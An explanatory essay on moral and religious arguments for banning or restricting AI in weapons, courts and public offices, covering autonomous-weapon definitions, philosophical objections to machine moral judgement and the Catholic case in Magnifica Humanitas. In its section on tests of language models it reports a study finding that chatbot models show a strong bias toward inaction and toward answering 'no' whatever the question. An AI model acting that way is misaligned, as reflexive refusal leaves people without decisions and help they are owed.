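# Religious and moral arguments for and against banning or restricting AI in weapons, courts and government

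## What is being restricted, and the kinds of moral argument

Armies, courts and public offices use artificial intelligence (AI) to help them decide whom to attack, whom to jail and whom to pay. Religious bodies, philosophers, soldiers, lawyers and governments disagree about how much of such a decision a machine may take over and whether the law should intervene. In paragraph 198 of *Magnifica Humanitas*, his May 2026 encyclical (a letter of papal teaching), Pope Leo XIV writes that some people think machines could tell right from wrong more consistently than humans do. *Magnifica Humanitas and Warfare Age AI*, a briefing by the United States Conference of Catholic Bishops (USCCB), reports his answer that moral judgement "cannot be reduced to calculation", since it involves conscience, personal responsibility and seeing the other as a person, and so nobody may hand "lethal or otherwise irreversible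 decisions" to artificial systems.

The claim about consistency concerns how good a machine's decisions would be, while the Pope's concerns what it is to decide. Someone could therefore grant that a machine would be more consistent than any judge and still agree with the Pope. Someone else could accept his whole account of moral judgement but reply that frightened soldiers exercise it so badly that a calculating machine would do less harm. Before weighing either position, it helps to know which machines are at issue and what people want to do about them.

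### Weapons

An autonomous weapon system is a weapon that, "once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". This is the US Department of Defense's wording, as quoted in DefenseScoop's *Pentagon updates guidance for development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems* (2023). The weapon's sensors (cameras, radar, heat detectors) scan the surroundings, and its software compares what they detect with a stored description of a target. If the two match, the weapon attacks. The person who switched it on may therefore not know exactly what it will hit, or when or where, as the Turkish news outlet Anews points out. Some autonomous weapons do not use AI.

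*Warfare* (2026), a short reference entry on autonomous weapons, gives the example of a sentry gun that fires at anything moving inside a set area. The gun is autonomous even though its commander can turn it off, because it selects and attacks targets itself. The Pentagon's definition likewise includes "operator-supervised" weapons, which a person can override but which can attack without that person's approval.

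Writers often sort weapons by whether a person is "in", "on" or "out of" the loop. Roughly, a weapon with a person in the loop cannot attack without that person, a weapon with a person on the loop can attack unless the person stops it, and a weapon with nobody in the loop selects and attacks targets by itself. Sources use these terms differently. *Warfare* treats "on the loop" as another name for semi-autonomous, but Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* matches semi-autonomous to "in the loop" and puts "on the loop" closest to the operator-supervised weapons that the Pentagon counts as autonomous. It is clearer to ask whether a person picked the target and whether a person had to approve the strike.

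With an ordinary remotely piloted drone the answer to both is yes. The pilot may sit a continent away, but distance is not autonomy. (The same aircraft with different software might well be an autonomous weapon, so its shape is no guide.)

Software that recommends targets is a harder case. It sifts intelligence such as images, intercepted calls and records of movement, and produces a list of people or buildings to attack. An officer decides whether to attack, and a separate weapon carries out the strike. The software falls outside the Pentagon's definition because it doesn't carry out the attack itself. But an officer who approves each name after a few seconds' glance has arguably entrusted the decision to the software, which is what the Pope condemns. A moral objection can therefore apply to systems that the legal definition leaves out.

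Diplomats negotiating under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a UN treaty framework, have had to define autonomous weapons in words that 128 states could accept. A Group of Governmental Experts (GGE) there has drafted a description of "lethal autonomous weapon systems" (LAWS). The December 2025 draft, GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), describes such a system as a combination of weapons and other components that "can identify, select, and engage a target, without intervention by a human operator". A weapon still counts if an operator set the target's parameters beforehand, or if its users intend only to destroy objects or injure people, despite the word "lethal". The version that the experts adopted in September 2026 keeps this core, judging by the extracts in InfoCom's *ΟΗΕ* (2026), a Greek news report.

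Just before that adoption, the group's chair explained how to read the new text, according to a machine-made United Nations transcript. He said the test is what a system can do, regardless of the purpose its makers had in mind. It also matters who selects the targets. If officers have themselves identified a particular formation, they have chosen the targets. If they have named only a class of targets, and the system determines which members of the class to attack, the system counts as autonomous. On this reading, a weapon ordered to hit tanks would be autonomous, but one ordered to hit six specific tanks on a specific road would not. *Target Selection by AWS* (Sari, 2026), a legal working paper, notes that the Pentagon's definition requires an "operator" to be a person, so putting a second machine in charge of the first would not change whether the first counts as autonomous.

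### Three duties in the law of war

International humanitarian law, which governs conduct in war, already applies to autonomous weapons. Three of its duties come up repeatedly in the moral debate.

Distinction requires an attacker to tell combatants and military objects from civilians and civilian objects, and to attack only the first group. Proportionality forbids an attack, even on a lawful target, if the expected harm to civilians is excessive compared with the military advantage. Precaution requires the attacker to take feasible steps to spare civilians, such as rechecking the target, changing the time of the attack or calling it off.

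An attack on a lorry full of ammunition beside a school raises three questions. The first, distinction, is whether the lorry is a military object. The second, proportionality, is whether destroying it is worth the likely harm to the children. The third, precaution, is whether the attacker could wait until the school is empty. Better sensors plainly help with the first question. It is much less clear that they help with the second, which requires weighing children's lives against military advantage without a common unit of measurement. Anews reports that the UN human rights office has questioned whether machines can make such complex assessments at all.

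The law places these duties on states, parties to a conflict and individuals. As the GGE on LAWS put it in the December draft, machines have no such duties. Strictly speaking, the legal question is therefore whether people can comply with the law while using the weapon.

### Courts and public offices

Civil life has no definition as settled as the Pentagon's, but a similar ladder exists. The decisions at issue are high-stakes, meaning they can take or gravely alter a person's life, liberty or livelihood, often irreversibly. Suppose a benefits office suspects a claimant of hiding income.

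An advisory tool gives the official a score or a recommendation. The official decides, and the payments continue until she acts. A program that estimates for a judge how likely a defendant is to flee before trial works the same way.

A tool that decides subject to review stops the payments itself, and a person looks at the case afterwards if the claimant appeals or a rule requires a check. When a tool decides alone, it stops the payments and no one has the duty or the power to reconsider.

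The simplest way to tell these tools apart is to consider what happens if no human acts. The advisory tool then changes nothing for the claimant, while either deciding tool stops the payments. Review after the decision is still worth having, but it helps only people who know they can ask for it, and it comes late. Someone who wins an appeal after two months has still gone two months without money. A review that must happen before the decision takes effect is much closer to advice.

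The parallel with weapons is fairly good. Advice resembles having a person in the loop, and later review resembles having a person on the loop. The parallel fails when mistakes need to be reversed, since an office can pay back money, but no court can give back a year in prison and no army can undo a killing. In both settings, though, a tool's actual role can differ from its official one. People tend to accept a machine's output without adequate checking, which is known as automation bias. An official who signs whatever an advisory tool proposes is in effect letting it decide, without any change in the law.

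Somebody chose the score at which the software stops a payment, and somebody set the area that the sentry gun covers. Those people can answer for their decisions. But they were deciding about a type of case, before anyone knew about this claimant, and much of the moral argument is about whether she is owed a human decision about her own case.

### From a total ban to no special rule

"Restricting AI" can mean at least six things. The strictest is a total ban, under which nobody may use a machine for a given purpose, however well it works. Paragraph 198 calls for this where a decision is lethal or irreversible. In a courthouse, such a ban would rule out a machine that passes prison sentences, but not one that finds precedents for the judge.

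Others would ban only certain systems or uses. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) wants states to prohibit autonomous weapons that are unpredictable or directly target human beings, and to restrict the rest, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026). Diplomats call this the two-tier approach. Rules can also permit some uses of a single type of weapon and forbid others. Before the Pentagon revised its directive in 2023, Department of Defense rules let human-supervised autonomous weapons defend manned bases and platforms against attacks that were urgent or came in overwhelming numbers, but did not let them select human beings as targets. A justice ministry could similarly let software set parking fines but not prison terms.

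A moratorium suspends use until a set date, or until someone has shown that a condition holds, for example that the system makes no more wrongful identifications than trained people do. This puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to use the system. Calling for a moratorium rather than a total ban also means accepting that the right sort of proof would settle the matter.

A requirement for human control allows the machine to operate but regulates people's role in its use. The best-known term for this is "meaningful human control", though the December 2025 draft used "context-appropriate human judgement and control". Under that draft, states should limit the types of target, the duration, the area and the number of attacks that a weapon can carry out on its own. They should also prevent it from significantly changing its mission without human intervention, and be able to deactivate it in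 time. Governments can accept such wording but interpret it as requiring fairly little. Turkey told the closing session, according to the United Nations transcript, that it did not take the wording to require constant direct human control in every phase of a weapon's use.

Testing and audit duties apply to the machine and its makers. They include legal review before deployment, trials in realistic simulations and checks for bias in the data. The US Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* regulates autonomous weapons without banning them. It calls for technologies and data sources that the relevant personnel can understand, audit and explain. Such duties suit a benefits office at least as well as an army, since the office can rerun old cases and compare the results.

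The least restrictive view is that existing law is enough and AI needs no special rule. In the transcript of the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, Russia's delegate said that existing humanitarian law applies fully to weapons with AI, that he saw no convincing argument for additional prohibitions, and that each state should choose its own forms of human control. According to Reuters' *States reach agreement at autonomous weapons talks in Geneva*, the United States and Russia both prefer national guidelines to binding international rules. The equivalent view in civil life is that ordinary rights to a fair hearing and an appeal are already sufficient.

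### Intrinsic and contingent objections

The kind of objection an argument makes determines which of these restrictions it can support. An intrinsic objection would still hold if the machine performed perfectly, while a contingent objection depends on how the machine performs or how people use it, and could lapse if these improved.

The Pope's objection is intrinsic. If moral judgement needs a conscience and machines have none, even a machine that never hit the wrong person would not have made a moral judgement. The ICRC warns that users have trouble predicting and limiting the effects of autonomous weapons, and so may fail to protect civilians as the law requires. This objection is contingent, because engineers might solve the problem, perhaps for some weapons in some places, such as a gun that fires only at missiles over open sea.

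The difference matters because a contingent objection supports a ban only while the facts it relies on hold. Someone who opposes machine sentencing purely because today's software is biased has given a good reason for a moratorium or strict testing. If the bias is removed, they must either accept machine sentencing or acknowledge that bias was not their only objection.

Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026) lists unlawful killings, indiscriminate attacks, algorithmic bias and the erosion of accountability among the dangers of autonomous weapons. The first three are contingent on how the weapons perform. Accountability is harder to classify. If the worry is that nobody can be blamed for a weapon's errors, then fewer errors would reduce it. But greater accuracy would not address the worry that somebody must answer for every killing, including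 the lawful ones.

Contingent objections can be strong and lasting, because some of the facts they depend on persist for a long time and others get worse as the technology improves. The UN human rights office has also warned, Anews reports, that autonomous weapons which target people could reach armed groups and criminal organisations unless states prohibit them. This objection is contingent because it depends on who gets the weapons. But improving the technology doesn't answer it, since more accurate and reliable weapons are more attractive to gangs, so the objection might justify a ban for generations.

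An intrinsic objection need not be decisive. Someone can believe that there is always something wrong in letting a machine choose whom to kill and also believe that saving a great many civilians would outweigh it. An intrinsic objection justifies a total ban only with the further premise that no benefit can justify the wrong. Religious writers often hold this premise, and critics of a ban often attack it rather than the objection itself.

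The distinction also appears in treaty language. The December draft called for commanders to show "due regard for ethical considerations" in addition to meeting their legal duties. The final version dropped the reference to ethics, according to Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026), but kept the requirement of human control and judgement as a means of complying with the law. A requirement justified by compliance is open to a contingent challenge, because its rationale weakens if the machine's users are shown to comply better with less control.

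Many of the intrinsic objections rest on the idea of a moral agent, a being that can act on moral reasons and be held responsible for what it does. A sane adult is a moral agent, but a landmine is not, and neither is a guard dog, however dangerous or well trained. A moral agent must be able to spare innocent people because they are innocent, and to answer for it if she does not. Sparing them by chance, as a coin toss sometimes would, is not enough. *Warfare* discusses a hypothetical future weapon with something akin to moral agency, able to debate the merits of its own actions, and adds that none exists. Nothing said so far rules out a machine that meets only the first half of the definition, responding to the reasons that make a killing wrong even though no one could sensibly punish or blame it.

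## Whether a machine can make a moral judgement

In *Autonomous Machines, Moral Judgment, and Acting for the Right Reasons*, Purves, Jenkins and Strawser (2015) give two arguments that no machine can respond to moral reasons. The first is that moral judgement cannot be reduced to rules, and machines can only follow rules. The second is that even a machine that always did the right thing would not do it for the right reasons. Neither argument appeals to God or to a religious idea of conscience, so an atheist can accept both.

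A soldier is guarding a checkpoint at dusk when a man walks towards him from the enemy's side with one arm raised and the other inside his coat. The law of war forbids attacking someone who is clearly surrendering. This man may be surrendering with a broken arm, or he may be holding a detonator. The soldier has a few seconds to decide. He faces a factual question about what is inside the coat, and a moral question about how much danger he must accept, for himself and the people behind him, to avoid killing a man who may be giving himself up.

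### The argument from rules

The codifiability argument runs as follows.

1. A machine can exercise moral judgement only if someone can write moral judgement down as a complete set of rules.
2. Nobody can write it down in that way.
3. So a machine cannot exercise moral judgement.
4. Whoever decides whom to kill in war must exercise moral judgement.
5. So a machine must not decide whom to kill in war.

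The first three lines follow the reconstruction in *Should We Stop Killer Robots?* (2015), a philosophy blog post, and the last two make the argument's application to war explicit. For morality to count as written down, a definition quoted in *On Controllability of AI* (2020) requires universal rules that "the morally uneducated person could competently apply in any situation". A rulebook that only wise people could use would not help a machine, because the machine would need the wisdom first.

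Trying to write a rule for the checkpoint shows the difficulty. "Never shoot anyone who raises both hands" does not protect the man with the broken arm, but it does protect a bomber who raises both of his. An amended rule might protect anyone who raises his hands as far as he is able, unless there are signs of a trick. But the soldier needed judgement mostly to recognise those signs. The philosopher John McDowell argued more generally in 1979, in a passage that the blog post quotes, that however subtle the code, cases will turn up in which applying it mechanically seems wrong. Jonathan Dancy goes further and holds that moral judgement does not work from general principles at all.

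Even philosophers who don't go as far as Dancy can accept that nobody can codify moral judgement. John Stuart Mill, a utilitarian, offered a general moral principle but thought that no one could frame rules of conduct that needed no exceptions. Followers of Kant tend to say that people need judgement even to describe what they propose to do, before any principle can apply to it. *Autonomous Weapons and the Nature of Law and Morality* (2016) defends the opposite view, that law and morality are rule-like and therefore well suited to automation.

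Even if McDowell is right about morality as a whole, some narrow tasks may need very little moral judgement. *The Moral Case for the Development of Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Blog of the APA, 2022) gives the example of Harpy, a munition that circles over a limited area looking for enemy radars. A radar can't surrender, though its crew can, which is a reason to keep the area small and the flight short. The argument from rules is therefore much stronger against weapons that target people than against those that target equipment.

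### Machines that learn from examples

Purves and his co-authors spent little time on the premise that a machine needs written rules, which they seem to have thought obvious. They cited Hubert Dreyfus, a philosopher who had long argued that no list of separate instructions could reproduce the unspoken knowledge people use to make decisions. The premise fairly described much of the AI that Dreyfus first criticised.

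Engineers who wanted a surrender detector today would train a neural network rather than write a list of rules. They would collect thousands of recordings of people surrendering and not surrendering, label each one, and run a procedure that adjusts the numbers inside the network until its outputs match the labels. Language models, the programs behind chatbots, learn in a related way from an enormous body of human writing, including much moral argument, and then from further training on which answers people prefer. *Should We Stop Killer Robots?* objects to the premise on these grounds, arguing that programmers can have a machine infer its own moral principles from a large set of sample cases.

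Newer systems make the premise look weaker still. In *The End of Human Judgment in the Kill Chain?*, Davidovic (2026) describes a commander who tells a software agent in plain language that there may be a hostage on one of several trucks, and asks it to find out which. An agent built on a language model could search the sensor data, notice that three cameras had picked up a little blue matching the hostage's clothing, and report which truck the hostage was probably on. Nobody would have programmed the goal beforehand. Davidovic argues that if such agents helped to choose targets, they would take over the interpreting and leave people too little of the judgement that rules on human control require.

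A defender of Purves and his co-authors could reply that a trained network does follow rules, because it runs on a computer that executes instructions one at a time. It does, but those instructions are about multiplying and adding numbers, not about surrender, so the reply changes the meaning of "rules". A machine can evidently produce verdicts without moral rules that a person could state and apply. If "rules" means any step-by-step procedure, however long and unreadable, then a machine does need one, but McDowell has not shown that moral judgement lacks one, because his point was about what people can put into words. For example, a perfect simulation of a wise person's brain would be such a procedure, though nobody could read a moral principle off it.

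The argument from rules therefore needs a further premise, most likely a theory of the mind. Purves and his co-authors do not commit to one, but they list several things that moral judgement might require, including conscious experience, practical wisdom and the ability to adjust principles and intuitions until they fit together. They claim that a programmed machine can have none of these. They admit that they could be wrong, but say that if they are right, the claim holds for every future machine too. The logic is sound, since an objection can be intrinsic without being certain. But a legislature that banned a weapon on this ground alone would be relying on one side of an unsettled dispute about the mind.

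A more modest, contingent version of the argument from rules remains. A trained system generalises from the cases in its data, and the man with one hand in his coat may resemble none of them. The system will often produce an answer anyway. *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems* (Wood and Rebera, 2026) raises the concern that users, and often developers too, cannot see how such a system gets from its inputs to its outputs. They may therefore be unable to predict which mistakes it will make. This is a serious reason for caution at a checkpoint, though better testing could reduce this problem, and soldiers also meet cases that nobody trained them for.

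The argument is also harder to defend when machines lack moral judgement but make fewer mistakes. Purves and his co-authors distinguish three kinds of mistake. A soldier makes an empirical mistake if he takes a phone for a detonator, a moral mistake if he recognises that a man is surrendering but shoots him anyway because guarding prisoners is a nuisance, and a practical mistake if he decides to hold fire but reacts too slowly. They grant that machines might make fewer empirical and practical mistakes than soldiers. The blog post gives an invented example in which a soldier with sound moral judgement picks the wrong target 20% of the time, and a machine with no moral judgement does so 5% of the time. Over a hundred attacks, the soldier would make fifteen more wrongful attacks than the machine. Anyone who still prefers the soldier must think that his judgement matters apart from its results.

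### The argument from reasons

The right-reasons argument is meant to explain why it might be wrong to let a machine make moral decisions even if its decisions were as good as a good soldier's.

1. Whoever decides whom to kill ought to act for the right reasons.
2. To act for a reason, one must take something as counting in favour of the act, and a machine has no beliefs, desires or other attitudes with which to do this.
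3. So a machine never acts for the right reasons, whatever it does.
4. So there is always a moral objection to letting a machine decide whom to kill.

Purves and his co-authors think something is missing when a machine spares a man who has surrendered, even though the man survives. A good soldier would hold his fire because the man had given himself up, whereas the machine does so because a number stayed below a threshold.

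Purves and his co-authors base their case for the first premise on a comparison, which Madock (2024) recounts in *Robot warfare*. A soldier fights in a just war of self-defence because he hates the enemy's race, but he follows every rule and kills only people he may lawfully kill. They expect most of us to think it wrong to send him to war, and they attribute this reaction to his reasons for fighting. But a machine has no malice, so they add a second soldier, a sociopath who also follows the rules and is unmoved by killing. If sending him would also be wrong, they argue, then lacking good reasons is objectionable even without bad ones, and the machine is in the same position as the sociopath.

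Even when we assume that outcomes are equal, reasons can seem to matter, often because they help us predict outcomes. We would not want the soldier who hates the enemy at a checkpoint on a night when no one is watching. In the example he never breaks a rule, but that is hard to keep in mind, and some of our unease about him is probably a prediction that he will break one. That part of the unease is not evidence about a machine that we have assumed will behave well.

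Someone might also object that a soldier's reasons affect how we should judge him, but not how we should judge his shot. If an officer arrests a burglar out of spite, the arrest is still lawful and the burglar has no claim to go free. If reasons bear only on a person's character, they give us no grounds to fault a machine that has no character. Purves and his co-authors reject this because they think a police officer's intentions affect how we should judge what he does on duty. They also ask us to imagine a state that deployed racist soldiers as a matter of policy. Most people would object to the policy as well as to the men. This seems right, but that state would be endorsing contempt for the people its soldiers killed, and a state can buy a machine without feeling contempt for anyone.

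The sociopath is the more important comparison, and I think the weaker one. He is alarming and pitiable because he lacks something that people ought to have. A rifle lacks it too, but nobody objects to rifles for that reason. Purves and his co-authors can answer that a rifle doesn't choose who dies. They accept the odd consequence that a landmine able to tell soldiers from children would face a moral objection that an ordinary mine does not, because it would be choosing its victims without the right reasons. They allow that such a mine might still be better overall, since it would spare the children.

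The objection is intrinsic, but other considerations can outweigh it. Purves and his co-authors say they are not arguing for an absolute prohibition. Saving enough lives could justify using an autonomous weapon. By itself, the right-reasons argument supports a presumption against such weapons, which their defenders would have to overcome.

Others think that even the presumption goes too far. Young's *Should Autonomous Weapons Need a Reason to Kill?* (2022) compares autonomous weapons with real soldiers, who are likely but not certain to act for the right reasons. Young would rather deploy a machine that cannot act for a wrong reason. He thinks that preferring regular troops for their reasons alone makes sense only if we imagine ideal troops. This is a strong point against comparing a real machine with an imaginary soldier, but it does not refute the first premise, because the machine acts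 from neither hatred nor respect.

Madock tries to refute the right-reasons argument by imagining two countries that agree to fight a war entirely with machines, in an area without civilians, and to accept the result. Nobody dies, so he argues that such a war must be permissible, yet the right-reasons argument implies that it is wrong because the machines have no reasons. The refutation doesn't quite work, because the argument applies to machines making decisions about life and death, and in Madock's war they make none. Purves and his co-authors could add that, even if some objection remained, the lives saved would outweigh it. Madock says that he isn't advocating deployment, but wants philosophers to look harder for what is wrong with it.

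Perhaps the relevant reasons belong to a person rather than the machine. The Blog of the APA article argues that such weapons get their goals from us, and that they can malfunction but not commit war crimes, because morality is a property of the whole arrangement of people and equipment. On this view, the reasons for killing the man at the checkpoint are those of the commander who placed the weapon there. This is plausible for a radar-hunting munition but less so at the checkpoint, where the commander settled on her reasons before the man arrived, so they can't include anything about him. Similarly, when somebody chose the score that would stop payments to the benefits claimant in the previous section, their reasons couldn't include anything about her.

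Two of the three philosophers have since restated the complaint. Skerker, Purves and Jenkins object in *Autonomous Weapons Systems and the Moral Equality of Combatants* that an artificial agent cannot understand the value of a human life. This turns the complaint into an argument about respect by shifting the emphasis from the agent's motives towards what the agent owes the person it kills.

### Agency as a matter of function

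Some philosophers would reject the question about inner reasons. In *On the Morality of Artificial Agents* (2004), Luciano Floridi and J. W. Sanders define an agent as something that interacts with its surroundings, can change its state without an outside prompt, and can alter the rules by which it changes, roughly by learning. They count it as a moral agent if its actions can cause moral good or harm, even if it has no consciousness or feelings.

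A sentry that learns would count as a moral agent on this definition as soon as it could shoot the wrong person. A terrible sentry would count as much as a good one, so the definition gives us no reason to put a machine on guard. Floridi and Sanders also separate being the source of a harm from being to blame for it. People may correct, disconnect or delete a harmful program without supposing that it deserves punishment. A machine can therefore be a "moral agent" in their sense, and we can assess its conduct in moral terms, even if it cannot answer for what it does.

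Wendell Wallach and Colin Allen's *Moral Machines* (2009) offers a scale that is more useful for the checkpoint. The lowest level is what they call operational morality, where designers foresee the situations and build in the responses, as with a sentry that never fires at anyone with both hands up. The next is functional morality, where the machine itself can assess and respond to some morally important features of a situation, for instance by weighing signs of surrender against the danger to people behind the barrier. Full moral agency is higher still. Bellaby's *Can AI Weapons Make Ethical Decisions?* (2021) argues that autonomous weapons are not full ethical agents because their coding restricts them, but someone could agree with him and still place them partway up Wallach and Allen's scale.

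Even blame can be understood in terms of its function. The Gradient's *Reasons to Punish Autonomous Robots* argues that military robots will certainly make mistakes, and that it would be useful for them to interpret human blame and respond appropriately. Blame would then work as a kind of correction. A critic will object that a robot could change its behaviour after a reprimand without being ashamed. A functionalist can agree, but ask what shame would add if the behaviour had changed as it should.

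The functionalist's best point is that we never inspect one another's reasons directly. A court martial judges a soldier's reasons by what he said and did, so the functionalist asks why we should demand more of a machine. I think we should because the judges already know a good deal about what the soldier is like. He is the same kind of creature as they are, and when he says that he saw a frightened man and couldn't shoot, they know from their own lives what usually leads someone to say that. A language model learned to produce such words from people who meant them, so the same sentence is weaker evidence when it comes from the model, though it isn't worthless.

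### The reply from practical wisdom

Virtue ethics, the tradition that starts from good character rather than rules or results, gives a fuller account of what the machine might lack. Its central idea here is practical wisdom, the trained ability to see what matters in a particular case and act well on it. As Wood and Rebera describe Aristotle's model, the virtuous person sees what to do, does it and feels good about it. Rules help her mainly in unusual cases where even experience leaves her unsure.

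Wood and Rebera's military example is the "naked soldier", an enemy who is bathing or enjoying the sun when someone gets him in their sights. He is a lawful target, and a targeting system may classify him correctly but miss the features that make a person hesitate. Whether it is wrong to shoot him is disputed, and their argument does not rely on an answer. They stress that something important can make a person stop even if they weren't looking for it. The soldier at the checkpoint who was told to watch for weapons may also notice that the man is crying.

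Engineers could train a system to notice tears and bathing, but then some other detail would turn up that no one had included. Wood and Rebera say that no training could cover every factor that might bear on a decision to kill. They also argue that if anyone could codify these human abilities, somebody would probably have coded them into the systems already. That inference is weak now that trained systems do many things nobody knows how to code. People don't reliably notice what matters either, especially when they are frightened or have been awake for two days.

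The virtue ethicist's position is ironic because Aristotle thought people acquire virtue by practice and habit rather than by memorising principles, which sounds more like machine learning than old-fashioned programming. But the human learner comes to care, taking pleasure in acting well and feeling ashamed when she acts badly. If caring is what separates her from a neural network, then the argument from practical wisdom leads back to the right-reasons argument, with a better description of what a right reason is. *A Dilemma for Moral Deliberation in AI* (Jenkins and Purves, 2016) likewise treats as plausible the claim that robots will lack capacities indispensable to human moral decisions, and it names empathy.

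Wood and Rebera do not conclude that armies should ban opaque systems. They treat judgement as a limited resource. For example, a commander who can handle the present attack but expects to be overwhelmed if the enemy opens another front might let a system shoot down incoming missiles and drones by itself, to save her judgement for other decisions. By default, they would still not use an opaque system, and they would keep such systems away from commanders who cannot recognise their own limits. This is sensible, but it relies heavily on commanders' self-knowledge. The argument is conceptual. Wood and Rebera did not test whether commanders can tell when their judgement is running out, and an exhausted commander may not notice.

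### What tests of language models have found

*AI language model rivals expert ethicist in perceived moral expertise* (Dillion, Mondal, Tandon and colleagues, 2025) compared advice from OpenAI's GPT-4o with that of the philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah on 50 dilemmas from The Ethicist, his New York Times advice column. The 900 Americans who rated the advice found GPT-4o's, on average, slightly more moral, trustworthy, thoughtful and correct than Appiah's. In a separate study, an older model, GPT-3.5 Turbo, did better than a sample of ordinary Americans at justifying moral verdicts.

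The result is impressive, but it shows how the advice came across to the members of the public who rated it, and a reader can find an answer thoughtful when it is wrong. The task also leaves out much of what practical wisdom is supposed to do. Someone who writes to an advice column has already noticed a moral problem and picked out the facts that seem to matter, whereas the soldier at the checkpoint has to do both before deciding how to act.

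In *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making*, Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2025) gave 22 dilemmas to several models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5, and to a representative sample of 285 Americans. Where self-interest conflicted with the common good, the models were more altruistic than the people. Where a rule conflicted with a better overall result, the models showed a stronger omission bias than the people did, meaning they preferred to do nothing even when acting would do less harm. A preregistered second study with 474 participants found this again, and a third with 491 found it in everyday dilemmas adapted from Reddit posts.

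In the second study, most of the models also leaned towards answering "no" whatever the question, a bias the human participants did not share. Such a model may answer no when asked whether the soldier should shoot the approaching man, and no again when asked whether he should hold his fire, even though the two answers contradict each other. Cheung and her co-authors compared models before and after the training that turns them into chatbots, and concluded that this training was the likely source of both biases.

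These results cover models from 2024 and earlier, which their makers have since replaced, so we can't infer from them how a 2026 model would answer. If chatbot training caused the biases, different training might remove them. An objection to machine judgement based on these biases applies only to systems that have them, and may already be out of date for some.

Good answers count against the premise that a machine needs written moral rules, because nobody gave GPT-4o a rulebook for the column's letters. They are much weaker evidence that a model responds to moral reasons rather than to wording that usually goes with them. One way to test this is to vary the case. The verdict should probably change if the man takes his empty hand out of his coat, but it should stay the same if the experimenter changes only his nationality or reverses the phrasing of the question. A model that passed thousands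 of such tests on unfamiliar cases would have a good claim to what Wallach and Allen call functional morality, at least for cases described in writing. A weapon would also have to detect for itself that the man's hand was empty.

Results of this kind, whether a perfect score or a chatbot's mistakes, can neither refute nor support the right-reasons argument, because Purves and his co-authors grant from the start that the machine makes good decisions.

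## The Catholic argument and the dispute over just war

Pope Leo's argument in *Magnifica Humanitas* also concerns what a machine lacks rather than how often it errs, so no test score would refute it either. It is stricter than the right-reasons argument because Leo states his rule without exceptions, while Purves and his co-authors allowed that saving enough lives could outweigh their objection.

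He spreads the argument over several paragraphs and leaves some of its steps unstated. With those filled in, it goes like this.

1. An AI system has no body, no experience and no moral conscience.
2. Moral judgement takes conscience, personal responsibility and recognition of the other as a person.
3. So an AI system cannot make moral judgements.
4. A decision to kill, or to do something else that no one can undo, needs a moral judgement.
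5. Nobody may entrust a decision to something that cannot make the judgement it needs.
6. So nobody may entrust lethal or otherwise irreversible decisions to an AI system.

Leo's claim about what AI lacks is in paragraph 99. In paragraph 198 he moves directly from his account of moral judgement to the prohibition with a "therefore", so lines 3 to 5 are a reconstruction.

### Which steps depend on religion

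An atheist could accept every line of the argument. Its religious basis appears when someone asks why a line is true, most obviously with conscience. The Catechism, the Church's official summary of its teaching, defines conscience as a judgement of reason by which a person recognises whether a particular act is right or wrong. That definition doesn't mention God, but the Church also teaches that in conscience a person is alone with God and hears his voice, which no engineer could build into a machine. Someone who accepts only the definition would still have to be persuaded that no machine could ever reach a moral verdict by reasoning, and philosophers have not settled that question.

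A conscience can be mistaken on either description, as the Church admits. Leo therefore need not believe that the soldier at the checkpoint would shoot fewer innocent people than a machine would.

The Catholic argument about judgement also involves the body. In *Magnifica Humanitas*, a commentary with the same title as the encyclical, the Jesuit priest Spadaro (2026) stresses the Christian belief that God took on human fragility instead of upgrading people from outside. A secular version of the argument is that a soldier who can bleed knows something about what a bullet would do to another person. But people sometimes judge well about harms they could never suffer themselves, so physical vulnerability can't be all that a machine lacks.

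The US bishops add a more distinctly religious reason in the USCCB's *Magnifica Humanitas and Warfare in the Age of AI* (2026). They say that judgements over life and death must stay bound to living consciences, and they quote a psalm in which God gives the earth "to the children of Adam". They seem to mean that people hold this authority on trust and have no right to pass it on. That would strongly support line 5, but only for people who believe in the trust, and even they might wonder why it rules out this kind of delegation in particular.

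The Holy See, the Church's central government, takes part in the Geneva talks on autonomous weapons in its own right, but does not cite the psalm there. In a working paper for the November 2026 conference, it said that machines "can make only calculations", according to Payne's *Vatican To UN Weapons Conference*, and then repeated Leo's account of moral judgement almost word for word. RIIAL's *Santa Sede*, an article from a Latin American Catholic network, calls this an anthropological claim, or one about what human beings are. Diplomats of any religion or none can debate such a claim.

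Line 5 is probably the weakest for these diplomats. People already entrust lethal matters to things that cannot judge. A car's airbag "decides" in a few thousandths of a second whether to go off, and very occasionally kills someone, yet nobody thinks the manufacturer has handed a moral decision to a sensor. The natural reply is that engineers and regulators made the moral decision beforehand and the airbag only carries it out, but a commander who sets up a sentry gun can say the same. Leo therefore needs a way to distinguish a machine that decides from one that carries out a decision.

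### Choosing and deciding

Leo's predecessor, Pope Francis, had drawn a similar distinction in June 2024, when he told G7 leaders that machines make technical choices by algorithm, whereas human beings also decide, in their hearts. He also told them that "no machine should ever choose to take the life of a human being", in the English version given in Human Rights Watch's *Vatican Urges Strict Regulation of Artificial Intelligence in War* (2026).

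That August, Archbishop Ettore Balestrero, who represents the Holy See at the UN in Geneva, tried to make the distinction more precise. He said an ethical decision takes into account the results of an action as well as the values at stake and the duties that follow from them (Vatican News, *Святий Престол*, 2024, in Ukrainian).

This helps with the airbag, whose designers could weigh the values and duties in advance because one crash is much like another and nothing morally important is left to settle when the sensor fires. The people who set up the gun at the checkpoint did not know that a man with a broken arm would come along, so much was still unsettled when he did. We might therefore say that a machine carries out a human decision if people have already dealt with every moral question the case will raise, and that otherwise they have entrusted the decision to the machine. Neither Francis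 nor Balestrero puts it this way, but it fits what both say.

The distinction doesn't show that a machine could never decide. A designer could build a system that gives weight to duties as well as results, and this would seem to meet Balestrero's description. He rules out such a system separately, saying that no set of algorithms can replicate the human capacity for moral judgement "no matter how complex", in the wording of The Catholic Herald's *Vatican calls for end to 'killer robots' arms race* (2025). This repeats the claim in line 3, so the distinction clarifies the argument but gives a sceptic no new reason to accept it.

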